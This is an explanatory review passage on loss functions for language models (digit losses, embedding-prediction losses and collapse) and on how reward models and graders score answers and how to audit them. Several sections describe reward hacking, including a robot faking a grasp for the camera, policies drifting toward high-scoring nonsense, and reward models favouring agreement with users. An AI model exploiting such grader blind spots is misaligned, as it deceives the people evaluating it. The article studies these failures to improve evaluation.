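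The gains are smaller in models that are already good at maths. In *DEL*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) trained five models with different losses and averaged their accuracy over seven maths benchmarks. One loss, DIST², replaces the single correct digit with a target that also gives some probability to its neighbours. Their own loss, the digit entropy loss (DEL), penalises probability on any wrong digit, however close it is to the correct one, and gives more weight to digits with a higher place value.

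| Model | Cross-entropy only | Number token loss | DIST² | DEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 45.2% | 47.4% | 47.6% | 49.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 52.8% | 53.8% | 53.1% | 55.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.2% | 55.6% | 54.6% | 56.5% |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.8% | 66.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.3% | 68.8% | 69.2% | 70.6% |

Zheng and colleagues argue that numerical distance is often the wrong criterion, because the digits in dates, addresses and serial numbers act as symbols. If a digit in a phone number should be 8, writing 9 makes the number as useless as writing 1. In an experiment with the smaller Qwen model, DEL without its place-value weights reached 55.1%, and adding the numerical distance used in the number token loss lowered this to 54.3%.

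Distance terms can also distort the model's confidence. When the correct digit Y is uncertain, the expected cross-entropy is lowest if the model's probabilities match the true ones. The expected Wasserstein term is the sum of p_v E|Y − v|, where p_v is the model's probability for digit v. It is lowest if all the probability is on the median digit, so it pushes the model towards more certainty than the evidence supports. DIST² pushes the model towards less certainty, since its targets contain uncertainty even where the answer is known. Zheng and colleagues measured both effects using entropy, which is higher when the probabilities are more spread out. For digits, entropy was about 0.1 under plain cross-entropy, well below that with the number token loss, and above 1 with DIST².

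### Comparing whole numbers

The number token loss weights every digit equally. If the correct answer is 5,000, it penalizes 6,000 and 5,001 by the same amount, because each has one digit that is off by one. In Zheng and colleagues' results on GSM8K, the number token loss reduced the average error at each of the five digit places, units through ten-thousands. But the error of the whole number, measured on a logarithmic scale, rose from 0.72 to 0.78, possibly because some answers had too many or too few digits. DEL reduced the whole-number error to 0.63.

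In *Advancing Sequential Numerical Prediction in Autoregressive Models*, Fei, Lu and colleagues (2025) try to account for the value of the whole number by combining a Wasserstein distance between digits with a penalty on the complete number. *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment* (2026) keeps to single tokens but uses a different distance between the predicted and correct values.

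Reinforcement learning can score a number by its value instead of its digits. In *Beyond Token-level Supervision*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025) let a model generate a complete number, then use the negative squared error of its value as the reward. If the target is 100, an answer of 101 gets a reward of −1 and an answer of 200 gets −10,000, although each has one wrong digit. Training then makes answers with higher rewards more likely.

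On 100 tasks that involved predicting a number from a table of data, this reduced the average error from 0.548 to 0.519. Further training with the number token loss left it at 0.548, and DIST² reduced it to 0.546. The comparison was somewhat unfair to these two losses because the numbers were in binary. A wrong binary digit is always off by 1, so the distance between digits doesn't show which errors are worse. But when Chen and colleagues repeated the test with every base up to 10, their best reward-based method still had the best fit. GRPO, a popular variant that divides the rewards by their standard deviation, did worse than the original model in base 10.

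The reward also makes the outputs less varied, because its expected value is highest when the model always gives the mean of the possible answers. Training reduced the entropy of the outputs by more than half. When the researchers drew many answers and kept whichever was closest to the truth, the original model did better than the reward-trained one. The training therefore helps a user who needs one accurate estimate, but not one who relies on the spread of the answers to judge uncertainty, for whom it makes the model worse.

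### Wording and facts in an average over tokens

Most text contains few numbers, and the more common difficulty is that many different wordings express the same fact. Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens. As in the earlier phone number example, one digit whose correct token has a probability of 0.01 adds 0.0046 to the average loss. If the model also assigns a higher probability to a different but equally good wording, it might give 100 of the tokens in the training text a probability of only 0.5. These tokens add 0.069, 15 times as much as the wrong digit.

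Word choice affects the loss as a measurement more than as a training signal. Suppose half of all writers use "begin" in some context and half use "start", and the model gives each a probability of 0.5. Every "begin" in the training data pushes its probability up, and every "start" pushes it down. Over many examples these pushes cancel, while the pushes from a fact the model consistently gets wrong add up. The loss values don't cancel, because each of these tokens adds 0.693. The average loss can therefore fall because the model predicts style better, even if it gets no better at predicting facts.

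A developer could give more weight to the tokens that carry the facts, but it is hard to know in advance which tokens these are. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (Prins, Punzo and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models on pairs of sentences that differ in one or a few words, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". It compared perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy, between prompts that labelled the sentences correctly and prompts that swapped the labels. In tests of pronouns and of whether a noun refers to a living thing, the words that differed explained at most half of the difference in perplexity, and the rest came from other tokens, including full stops. In a test of ambiguity, the words that differed sometimes explained the whole difference.

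### How a wrong copy can have almost no loss

The proof by Veličković and colleagues about copying strings of zeros and ones, mentioned earlier, explains how an average can hide a serious error. It applies to decoder-only Transformers, which predict each token from the ones before it. Their method of encoding positions must meet a technical condition called compactness, as most common methods do. The proof also assumes greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs the most probable token. It has four steps:

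1. A theorem by Pasten and colleagues says that such a model cannot react strongly to very small changes in a long input. If two inputs of equal length end in the same symbol and differ in a small enough fraction of their positions, the model gives almost the same probabilities for the next token.
2. Take an endless string and suppose that the model copies every opening stretch of it correctly, giving each correct bit a probability above one half by some fixed margin. Now flip one bit in a very long stretch. One bit is a small enough fraction for the theorem to apply.
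3. The probabilities barely change, so the model still outputs the original string. This is now a wrong copy, because it has the old value of the flipped bit.
4. The loss at the flipped bit is large but limited, because the proof assumes that the software keeps every probability above some tiny minimum. Dividing by the length of the string makes this loss negligible, and the losses at the other bits stay close to their original values.

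If the minimum probability is one in a million, the loss at the flipped bit is at most 13.8, which adds no more than 0.00014 to the average over a string of 100,000 bits. If the model copies the original with at least 99% confidence in each bit, the average loss on the wrong copy falls to about 0.01 or less as the string gets longer. With complete certainty, the loss and its gradient both approach zero. The gradient is an average over positions, and each position contributes its prediction error multiplied by a bounded factor. The prediction error at the flipped bit stays above one half, so the gradient vanishes only because averaging divides this error by the length. Averaging hides the failure in this way, but summing the losses instead would not produce a model that copies every string. The architecture causes the failure, and Pasten and colleagues' theorem holds whatever loss the developer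 chooses.

In the experiments with strings of zeros, the small Transformer had trained on strings of up to 16 bits. The results for Gemma 3 4B were noisier, partly because it sometimes predicted a new line or the end of its turn too early. With random sampling instead of greedy decoding, the model still tends to output the original string if the string is long enough for the theorem to apply and the model is confident enough to avoid random errors.

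Averaging is not the only reason why a better model can have a higher loss. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, is right with frequency a, and always gives its chosen answer a probability of c. Its average loss is

$$L=-a\log c-(1-a)\log(1-c)$$

A model that is right 80% of the time with 80% confidence has a loss of 0.50. One that is right 90% of the time with 99.9% confidence has a loss of 0.69, because each mistake has a loss of 6.9. Scoring the first model as better is reasonable if people will use the probabilities, but misleading if they will only use the answers.

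Veličković and colleagues tested how often this matters by training a Transformer to tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones, saving a copy of the model every 100 steps. On strings of up to 16 bits, the lengths used in training, copies with lower loss were more accurate, and the correlation between loss and accuracy was −0.94. On 128-bit strings the correlation was positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the highest losses. Cross-entropy was therefore a good guide for choosing a model only on inputs like those in training.

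### Predicting embeddings instead of tokens

A network can represent a word or a passage as an embedding, a list of numbers it computes from the text. If two wordings of the same idea have similar embeddings, a loss on embeddings will penalise a change of wording only slightly. In 2022, Yann LeCun proposed a general design that uses such a loss, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). One network encodes the visible part of the input, another encodes the target, and a predictor estimates the target's embedding from the visible part. The model does not have to reproduce details it cannot predict, such as which of two synonyms a writer chose.

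This approach works well for images and video. Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *LLM-JEPA*, adapt it to language models by adding an embedding term to the usual loss:

$$L=L_{\text{tokens}}+\lambda\,d\big(\text{predicted embedding},\ \text{target embedding}\big)$$

For example, the model learns to predict the embedding of a piece of code from the embedding of its English description. Huang and colleagues report better results than with next-token training alone. However, the method needs two versions of the same content, and most text has only one. *Semantic Tube Prediction* (2026) aims to get similar benefits from ordinary text, and *Semantic Step Prediction* (2026) describes the need for pairs as the problem it addresses.

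In *ER-JEPA*, Pu, Fan and Lian (2026) point out that closely matching embeddings do not guarantee accurate token predictions. ER-JEPA stores earlier training pairs and reuses relevant ones as extra examples for both parts of the loss. It did better than LLM-JEPA on tasks involving search patterns, school maths, database queries and general knowledge. The stored examples also give the model more training in predicting tokens, so the gain does not show that the embedding term became more useful.

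### Why embeddings collapsed without a token loss

All these methods keep the token loss. Dinh and Vo (2026), in *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, removed it and trained only on the squared error between embeddings. Predicting the mean of the possible targets minimises expected squared error, which is a problem when a gap in a sentence has several good answers. Suppose "She has an appointment with the ___" can end in "doctor" or "lawyer" with equal probability, and the two embeddings are a distance Δ apart. The best prediction is their midpoint, which may not correspond to any word, and the expected loss is Δ²/4.

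A better predictor cannot reduce this loss, but the encoder can reduce it by moving the two embeddings together. This shrinks Δ and erases the difference between a doctor and a lawyer. In the extreme case, called collapse, the encoder gives every text the same embedding and the loss is zero. Because φ is learned here, training can create new blind directions, whereas the perceptual losses for images use a frozen network whose blind directions stay fixed. Cross-entropy avoids the problem because its targets are fixed tokens, and the model can give "doctor" and "lawyer" a probability of 0.5 each.

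Dinh and Vo compared a text model with an image model of the same general design. They trained the text model on 100,000 English sentences from the web. In each sentence, they hid one to five stretches of one to five tokens each, and the model predicted their embeddings. The image model predicted the embeddings of hidden regions in 100,000 photographs. Both models encoded the targets with a slowly updated copy of the network that encoded the visible part, a common safeguard against collapse.

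The text model learned little about the hidden words from their context, and its estimated information about them stayed below 0.35 nats on held-out sentences. After 9,340 training steps, its loss on those sentences rose sharply. The effective rank of its embeddings, roughly the number of independent directions they use, eventually fell from about 4.7 to 1.6. The image model trained smoothly, and its effective rank stayed between 4.7 and 4.9. To measure ambiguity, the researchers filled each gap in 16 plausible ways and calculated how much the target embeddings varied. At step 9,340, the variance was 0.0116 for text and 0.0059 for images. The text variance later dropped to about 0.001 because the encoder had merged the alternatives. Five runs with different samples of sentences showed the same pattern.

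In a separate test, Dinh and Vo trained several models on 3 million sentences, froze their weights, and used their embeddings for other tasks. BERT learned to predict hidden tokens using a cross-entropy loss. Barlow Twins and BYOL learned to produce matching embeddings for two altered copies of a sentence.

| Training method | Film reviews: positive or negative | Sentence pairs: agree, conflict or neither |
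|---|---|---|
| BERT | 81.9% | 59.7% |
| Barlow Twins, hidden words | 64.3% | 45.6% |
| BYOL, replaced words | 61.8% | 44.0% |
| BYOL, hidden words | 50.2% | 34.3% |
| Embedding prediction alone | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| Guessing | 50.0% | 33.3% |

The two BYOL results support the explanation based on ambiguity. The method learned something useful when one copy of the text had some words replaced with plausible alternatives and the other was left intact. It did little better than chance when both copies had words hidden, which leaves more possible meanings open.

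The theory is less conclusive than the experiments. The proof that collapse raises the loss for images assumes that the target embeddings keep varying, but the target encoder is a copy of the other encoder, so it could collapse too. Identical embeddings would then give zero loss for images as well. The experiments cover one basic recipe, with a training schedule that Dinh and Vo chose because others made the text model collapse too quickly to study. An earlier system, data2vec, also predicted embeddings of hidden text and did well on standard language tests in 2022. Collapse is therefore a serious risk of this kind of loss, but developers can avoid it. Dinh and Vo conclude that a version for text has to preserve several plausible answers instead of averaging them.

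### Factual errors that leave embeddings similar

Even if the embeddings do not collapse, they may barely change when a fact does. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) changed only the key fact in correct answers to questions, then measured the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the correct and incorrect answers. Cosine similarity is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Over 1,000 pairs, the average similarity was 0.91 for a general-purpose text encoder. For the internal states of language models, the average was 0.87 on pairs such as "Paris is the capital" and "Madrid is the capital".

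For embeddings of length 1, the squared distance is 2(1 − s), where s is the similarity. A similarity of 0.91 gives a loss of 0.18, compared with 2 for texts whose embeddings are at right angles. Naming the wrong city in an otherwise matching sentence would therefore produce only 9% of the loss produced by changing the subject completely. Hoche and colleagues tested changed facts and names, but not negations. Adding "not" to a long sentence could cause the same problem, because it also leaves nearly all of the words the same.

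Models that classify whether one sentence follows from another made the opposite mistake, giving an average score of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers such as "It is Paris" and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris". A loss based on these scores would penalise harmless differences in length.

Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder specifically to compare facts. It reads the question along with each answer, and its training examples consist of two correct answers and one incorrect answer to the same question. The training loss is zero only if the similarity between the correct answers exceeds their similarity to the incorrect one by at least 0.2:

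$$L=\max\big(0,\ s_{\text{correct, incorrect}}-s_{\text{correct, correct}}+0.2\big)$$

Incorrect answers often share the topic and most of the wording of the correct ones, so the encoder has to tell them apart by the fact that differs. In methods that estimate a language model's uncertainty from how much its answers disagree, the encoder improved the results in 120 of 126 comparisons. This is good evidence that it compares answers better, but it was not used as a loss for training a language model. A model trained with that loss could still learn to produce wrong answers that the encoder scores as similar to correct ones.

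### When plain next-token training is enough

Plain cross-entropy has practical advantages that matter more as training data grows. Any text supplies its own targets, so training needs neither paired versions of the text nor a second network, whose mistakes the model could learn. Models trained with this loss can also represent meaning internally. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (Wyatt, Joshi and Salim, 2025) reviews evidence that models trained only to predict the next token form internal representations of people, places and other concepts that span several tokens. In one study, the middle layers of a 6-billion-parameter model contained enough information to predict two or three tokens ahead.

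Cross-entropy can also teach a model about numerical values without an explicit measure of the distance between them. If similar inputs in the training data lead to answers of 18, 19 and 20, a model that learns their probabilities will place its predictions in that range. Song and Bahri (2025) found in *Decoding-based Regression* that networks trained with cross-entropy to write numbers digit by digit predicted values as well as networks with a standard numerical output. Their experiments did not cover answers that mix numbers with other text, where averaging the loss over tokens can dilute an error in a digit.

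The case is weaker for tasks that require planning. During training, the model predicts each token from the correct previous tokens, so it can learn to continue a solution without learning how to find one. Wyatt and colleagues cite path-finding tasks on which models reached 100% accuracy in training and then failed completely when they had to produce the whole path themselves. Weighting some tokens more heavily would not remove this shortcut, but scoring the complete path would penalise the failure.

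For most text, a developer can therefore start with plain cross-entropy and add another term for a specific kind of error. The number token loss is easy to try for measurements, prices and estimates, preferably with a tokenizer that splits numbers into single digits. It is unnecessary for phone numbers and order codes, where every wrong digit is equally bad. If the output is a single number and only its accuracy matters, a reward on the complete value fits better. An embedding term makes sense when the data contain two forms of the same content, such as a request and the matching code, as long as the token loss is kept to preserve names, digits and negations.

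## Finding out what a reward model does and does not score

A reward model scores an answer without a target to compare it with. Developers train it on people's choices between answers, so those choices, as well as the model's formula, determine which changes to an answer leave its score the same. Developers can find some of these changes with algebra and others by editing answers and checking whether the score moves.

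### Training on pairs of answers

Good behaviour is often easier to recognise than to define. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had people compare short clips of two behaviours and trained a reward function to fit their choices. OpenAI's companion post, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), reports that a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these choices, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

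Developers train reward models for language models in much the same way. For a prompt x, someone chooses an answer y₊ over another answer y₋. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns the two scores into the probability of that choice:

$$P(y_+\text{ chosen over }y_-)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_+)-r(x,y_-)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The training loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over all pairs. It depends only on score differences between answers to the same prompt, so adding 100 to every score for one prompt does not change it. This means scores can't be compared across prompts, and a poem that scores 7 is not necessarily better than a proof that scores 5 for another prompt.

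In the usual design, described earlier, a small layer added to a language model computes the score. It takes a weighted sum of h, the features in the model's final internal state:

$$r=w\cdot h+b$$

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) builds a set of analysis tools on this formula. A change v in the features changes the score by w·v, so any change at right angles to w leaves the score the same and is called a blind direction. In one model Nadaf examines, h contains 4,096 numbers, so there are 4,095 independent blind directions.

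Suppose h had only two features, correctness and politeness, with weights of 1 and 2. An answer that loses 2 units of correctness and gains 1 unit of politeness keeps the same score. Both features affect the score, but politeness can make up for an error. The features of a real model rarely have names, and few edits to a text move h exactly at right angles to w. The formula proves that blind directions exist but does not show which errors lie along them.

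### When length and correctness go together

The weights also depend on which pairs people compared. Suppose that in every training pair, the chosen answer is correct and the rejected one is wrong and 100 words shorter. If the features are correctness (1 or 0) and length in hundreds of words, the two answers always differ by (1, 1). Their scores then differ by the sum of the two weights, so the loss depends only on that sum. The table shows three sets of weights and the probability, under each, that a correct answer is preferred to a wrong one that is 100 words longer.

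| Weight on correctness | Weight on length | Training loss | Probability for the short correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.049 | 95% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.049 | 50% |
| 0 | 3 | 0.049 | 5% |

The training data cannot distinguish these models, so something else determines which one training produces. Gradient descent that starts from zero increases both weights equally and ends in the middle row. If h represents the difference in length by 2 instead of 1, the weight on length grows twice as fast as the other weight, and the long wrong answer gets the higher score.

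Real data are less extreme, but a weaker correlation can still mislead. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a case in which a hidden factor makes answers both better and longer, but length itself does not affect people's preferences. An ordinary regression on length and a noisy measure of quality gives length a weight of about 0.53, because length contains information about quality that the noisy measure lacks. Removing the part of the other variables that length predicts reduces the weight to about zero.

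More data of the same kind do not help. In robot tasks, *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) finds that standard methods soon stop improving as the number of comparisons grows, and attributes this to their reliance on misleading features. A pair that separates the two features does help. For example, if people judge two correct answers of different lengths to be equally good, the loss on that pair is lowest when length has zero weight. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) chooses such ties by how much each one affects the model's reliance on an unwanted feature. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) argues that developers should vary the relevant factors deliberately instead of collecting whatever comparisons are available.

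Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, they prove that, under certain assumptions about how texts arise, a method can recover the wanted factors from the data even without a measure of the unwanted ones. Those assumptions must exclude the case in the table, where two features always occur together, because the data there are the same whichever weights are right, so no method can identify the right ones.

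### What unlimited comparisons leave open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) examines what would remain unknown about a reward function even with infinite data. It calls a reward partially identifiable if several reward functions would produce exactly the same data. This ambiguity is harmless if all of them lead to the same policy (the behaviour of the model trained on the reward).

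Judges who make mistakes can provide more information than judges who never do. If people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, we can infer the difference in score between two answers from how often people choose the better one. Choosing it 73% of the time means a difference of 1, and 95% means a difference of about 3. If people choose the better answer every time, we can learn little more than the order of the answers.

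A ranking of responses doesn't determine when a model should take a risk. Suppose a question is ambiguous, and a model can either guess, with a 50% chance of being right, or ask what the user meant. People always prefer a right answer to a clarifying question, and either of these to a wrong answer. Scores of 3, 1 and 0 fit these preferences, and so do scores of 1.5, 1 and 0. Asking scores 1 in both sets, while guessing has an expected score of 1.5 in the first and 0.75 in the second. Training on such comparisons could therefore teach the model either to guess or to ask.

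The extra information from mistakes also depends on people making them in the way the formula assumes, which Skalse and colleagues think is unlikely to hold exactly. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that when people's tastes differ, choices between two answers cannot show how the values of different answers vary together, but choices of the best of three can.

A change of environment adds uncertainty about the reward. Comparisons contain no information about events that were impossible in the environment where people made them. Demonstrations can leave the reward undetermined even for outcomes that did occur. Suppose an action leads to outcome A or B with equal probability, and its average reward is 1. A reward of 1 for each outcome fits the demonstrations, but so does 101 for A and −99 for B. If the action always leads to A in the new environment, its learned reward there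 could be any number. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which requires the reward to depend on the outcome as well as the action.

### Why high accuracy on test pairs does not guarantee a good policy

The standard test of a reward model is its accuracy, the share of new pairs in which it gives the better answer the higher score. A model can be almost perfect on this test and still lead to a terrible policy. Suppose true values lie between 0 and 1, and a reward model scores every answer correctly except for one rare type of confident nonsense, which has a true value of 0 but scores 10. If one answer in 10,000 is of this type, the average error is only 0.001, and the accuracy on random pairs is at least 99.98%. A policy that maximises the score would produce only this nonsense, but a test of 1,000 pairs would probably contain no example of it.

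The test error is an average over answers that existing writers or models produce, whereas training searches for the answer with the highest score. If nonsense answers are rare enough in the test data, the test error can be arbitrarily low even though nonsense still gets the highest score.

This does more harm when answers are selected more strongly for high scores. In best-of-n sampling, a model draws n answers and returns the one with the highest score. With 64 answers, it returns nonsense 0.6% of the time, and with 10,000 answers, 63% of the time. In reinforcement learning, developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model. The best policy then multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If the true values of ordinary answers are spread evenly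 between 0 and 1, nonsense makes up about 1% of the outputs at β = 2 and 56% at β = 1.

Experiments confirm that a reward model's accuracy is a weak guide to policy performance. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, compares nine strong reward models with scores between 49.8 and 68.5. The policies trained against them with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The lowest-scoring reward model produced a slightly better policy (60.2) than the highest-scoring one (59.8). With best-of-n sampling, however, the lowest-scoring reward model also gave the worst outputs. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) likewise finds a weak positive correlation between accuracy and policy performance, and reports that reward models of similar accuracy can produce policies that perform differently.

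This is partly because accuracy ignores the distance between scores. One reward model might score a good answer 1 and a bad one 0, while another scores them 0.501 and 0.500. Both rank the answers correctly, but the second gives policy training a signal a thousand times weaker. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make training arbitrarily slow for this reason. A perfectly accurate model is always optimal for best-of-n sampling, however, because that method uses only the order of the scores.

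A reward model can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. *R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write an explanation before their verdict. On one benchmark, their accuracy correlated at only 0.37 with the performance of the policies trained on them. A score that also took the quality of the explanation into account correlated at 0.95. The accuracies were all between 73% and 76%, and a range that narrow tends to weaken a correlation.

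A reward model can be flawed even when the policy trained with it performs well. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Duan and colleagues) shows that a reward model that worked for the policy trained alongside it can fail when developers reuse it to train a new policy from scratch. The new policy may try behaviours that the reward model's training feedback did not cover.

### What the judge sees

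Every judgment also depends on what the judge can see. OpenAI describes an early experiment on human feedback in which a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to hold its hand in front of it, which looked like a grasp from the camera's position. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped evaluators judge depth.

The camera produces a representation before the reward model computes any features. It flattens a three-dimensional scene into a picture, so distance along the line of sight is a blind direction. More judgments from the same camera would have had the same weakness, because a real grasp and a false one looked alike. The remedy had to add depth information to the picture. A second camera at another angle could also have supplied that information.

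Automatic graders also see only part of what a model produces:

- **Unit tests** run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. Suppose a program should identify leap years and the tests use 2023 and 2024. A program that accepts every year divisible by four passes both tests but is wrong about 2100. Adding 2100 to the tests exposes this error, but a program that rejects every century year would then pass, and it is wrong about 2000. Such tests also do not register whether the code is readable or secure.
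- **Final-answer graders** look at the result of a calculation. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, notes that even graders based on language models mostly match the model's answer against the correct one as strings of text. The reasoning is a blind direction, and a strict grader can also reject "1/2" when the expected answer is "0.5".
- **Rubrics** list criteria, each with its own weight, and an error that no criterion covers costs nothing. Many criteria reward the presence of something, such as a mention of side effects, so a longer answer has more chances to meet them. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a study by Mahmoud and colleagues in which such criteria made up 90.2% of the rubric weight. Longer answers to the same prompt met more of them, but length had no such relationship with criteria that reward the absence of something.

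For each grader, a developer can try to write two outputs that the grader couldn't distinguish, even though one is much worse. If such a pair is easy to write, the grader needs more information before anyone trains a model against it.

### How to audit a reward model with edited answers

No one can list every pair that a learned score confuses, but a developer can test specific suspicions by editing answers:

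1. Collect pairs in which the better answer is better for a reason that anyone can check, such as a correct calculation.
2. Change the style and keep the meaning. Rephrase the answers, lengthen them, reformat them or add a polite opening, then count how often the order of the two scores flips.
3. Change the meaning and keep the style. Alter one digit or name in the correct answer, or insert "not", and count how often the altered copy scores at least as high as the original.
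4. Have people check a sample of the edits, since a paraphrase can change the meaning by accident.

Flips in step 2 show that the score depends on something it should ignore, while failures in step 3 reveal differences between answers that the score does not register. A developer needs both tests, because a reward model that gave every answer the same score would produce no flips in step 2 despite missing every difference.

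How much an edit changes the score gap between two answers also matters. If the better answer leads by 2.0 points before an edit and by 0.1 afterwards, it still ranks first, but a slightly stronger edit would probably reverse the order. *DynaCF* (2026) therefore rewrites the better answer in several ways, averages the changes in its lead, and adds a penalty for each rewrite that reverses the order.

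A fall in accuracy can understate the number of flips. If an edit turns 10% of the rankings from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right, accuracy falls by 6 points even though 14% of the rankings have changed. Small tests are also imprecise. With 200 pairs and a flip rate of 15%, the margin of error is about 5 points.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) tests whether a behaviour affects the score by adding it to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. If adding it raises the score and removing it lowers the score, the reward model probably responds to that behaviour.

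### What audits have found

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 kinds of change to the answer pairs in RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. Some, such as paraphrases, preserve the meaning. Others, such as typing errors, affect both answers alike and so should not change their ranking. Ten leading reward models lost accuracy, often falling below the 50% expected from guessing. Among the seven that output a score directly, the model that was most accurate on the original pairs lost first place under 18 of the 28 kinds of change.

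In every pair of solutions to the benchmark's maths questions, the correct one had its final answer in a box and the wrong one had it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, reward-model accuracy fell from over 95% to as low as 73%, so some of the original accuracy came from recognising the format.

Wu and colleagues also tried a remedy. They trained a reward model to match human ratings s while giving similar scores to an answer y and its paraphrase ỹ:

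$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2+\alpha\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

The second term deliberately makes the reward model insensitive to paraphrasing. The table shows the accuracy of this model and of a standard one before and after the changes.

| Type of prompt | Standard model | Model trained on paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
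| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

The new model did worse on the original pairs but better on the changed ones, except for safety. It also became more robust to changes it was not trained on, such as added quotation marks. Rajput's earlier proof about uncovered directions would rule this out in a simple linear model, but a deep network uses the same parameters to respond to many kinds of change. When Wu and colleagues used each reward model to improve a language model, an AI judge preferred the results from the paraphrase-trained reward model in up to 59% of cases.

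*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) audited four recent reward models and an older one. To test for length bias, it compared wrong answers to school maths problems with correct answers that were either about 170 words long or expanded by a language model to about 480. The older model chose the correct answer more often when it was long, but several of the newer ones chose it less often, probably because their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers. An audit that tested only for that preference would have missed the bias against long answers.

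Fein and colleagues found several other problems:

- Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6%. All five models also preferred a confident wrong answer to a hesitant wrong one.
- When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models preferred agreement with the user in 24% to 63% of cases. These were questions on which the models chose correctly without the suggestion.
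- Moving the correct option to a different position in a list changed the results by between 2% and 28%.
- Scores had weak correlations with how closely an answer resembled the style of particular language models, averaging about 0.1 and reaching 0.2 to 0.4 for some of them.

Most of these tests used questions with a definite answer, so they give less information about essays or advice.

Benchmarks can also contain shortcuts. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2 for surface features that predict which answer is labelled better. The label was related to the use of headings in the questions about factual accuracy, and apologetic refusals were a very strong sign of the preferred answer in the safety questions. A reward model could use such cues to score well without judging the content, so an audit should also check its own test pairs for them.

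A list of edits covers only the faults that someone thought of. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, search for others, much as the eigen-distortion experiments searched for image errors. They start with a language model that writes good answers. At each step, they choose one of its most probable next words to lower the reward while keeping the text fluent. The result should be a good answer with an undeservedly low score. To find bad answers with high scores, they start with a model trained to write bad answers and choose words that raise the reward.

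Random edits and edits based on a list of attributes produced many bad answers with high scores but few good answers with low scores. The guided search found both kinds. Adding corrected examples to the training data made the reward model more robust on average to padding, repetition, capital letters and misspellings. AI judges decided which generated answers were good or bad, so the search could miss errors that the judges share with the reward model.

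### Faults that text metrics had first

Gehrmann argues that researchers could have expected many of these faults. Like reward models, automatic metrics for translations and summaries take a text and return a score, and researchers trained language models against such metrics long before the current reward models existed. Early metrics counted the words that an output shared with a reference text, and training on them produced the right words in sentences that were not fluent. Metrics that compare meaning reduced the problem. But both metrics and reward models remain vulnerable to misleading correlations, and their scores are often poorly calibrated, meaning that the size of a score difference does not reliably indicate the difference in quality.

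The two fields rarely use each other's work. In Gehrmann's sample of papers from 2021 to 2025, fewer than 10% of citations crossed from one field to the other. To show what they miss as a result, Gehrmann tested CometKiwi, a small translation metric from 2022, on a reward model benchmark that had included no such metric. The numbers are how often each system picked the better of two translations.

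| Translation | CometKiwi | GPT-4o | Aya Expanse 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 59% | 71% | 62% |
| English to German | 68% | 61% | 69% |
| Chinese to English | 59% | 77% | 76% |
| English to Chinese | 86% | 80% | 79% |

CometKiwi did best on translations into Chinese, about as well as the best model on those into German, and clearly worse on those into English. This result supports testing specialised metrics alongside reward models, but not replacing one with the other.

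In another test, language models judged whether a summary was supported by its source. They agreed with human ratings less well than an older metric trained for the task did. Two of the models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with each other 89% of the time, while human raters agreed with each other only 73% of the time. Gehrmann suggests that the two models rely on similar features of the text. A second language model may therefore have many of the same blind directions as the first, so its agreement is weak evidence that a score is right.

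### Looking inside the reward model

Audits show that a score depends on something it should ignore, and interpretability tools can help locate the cause. The internal state of a Transformer is a sum of contributions from its layers, so the score w·h is also a sum, with one term for each contribution. Nadaf computed these terms for two reward models. In both, the final block of the last layer was nearly always among the ten largest contributors.

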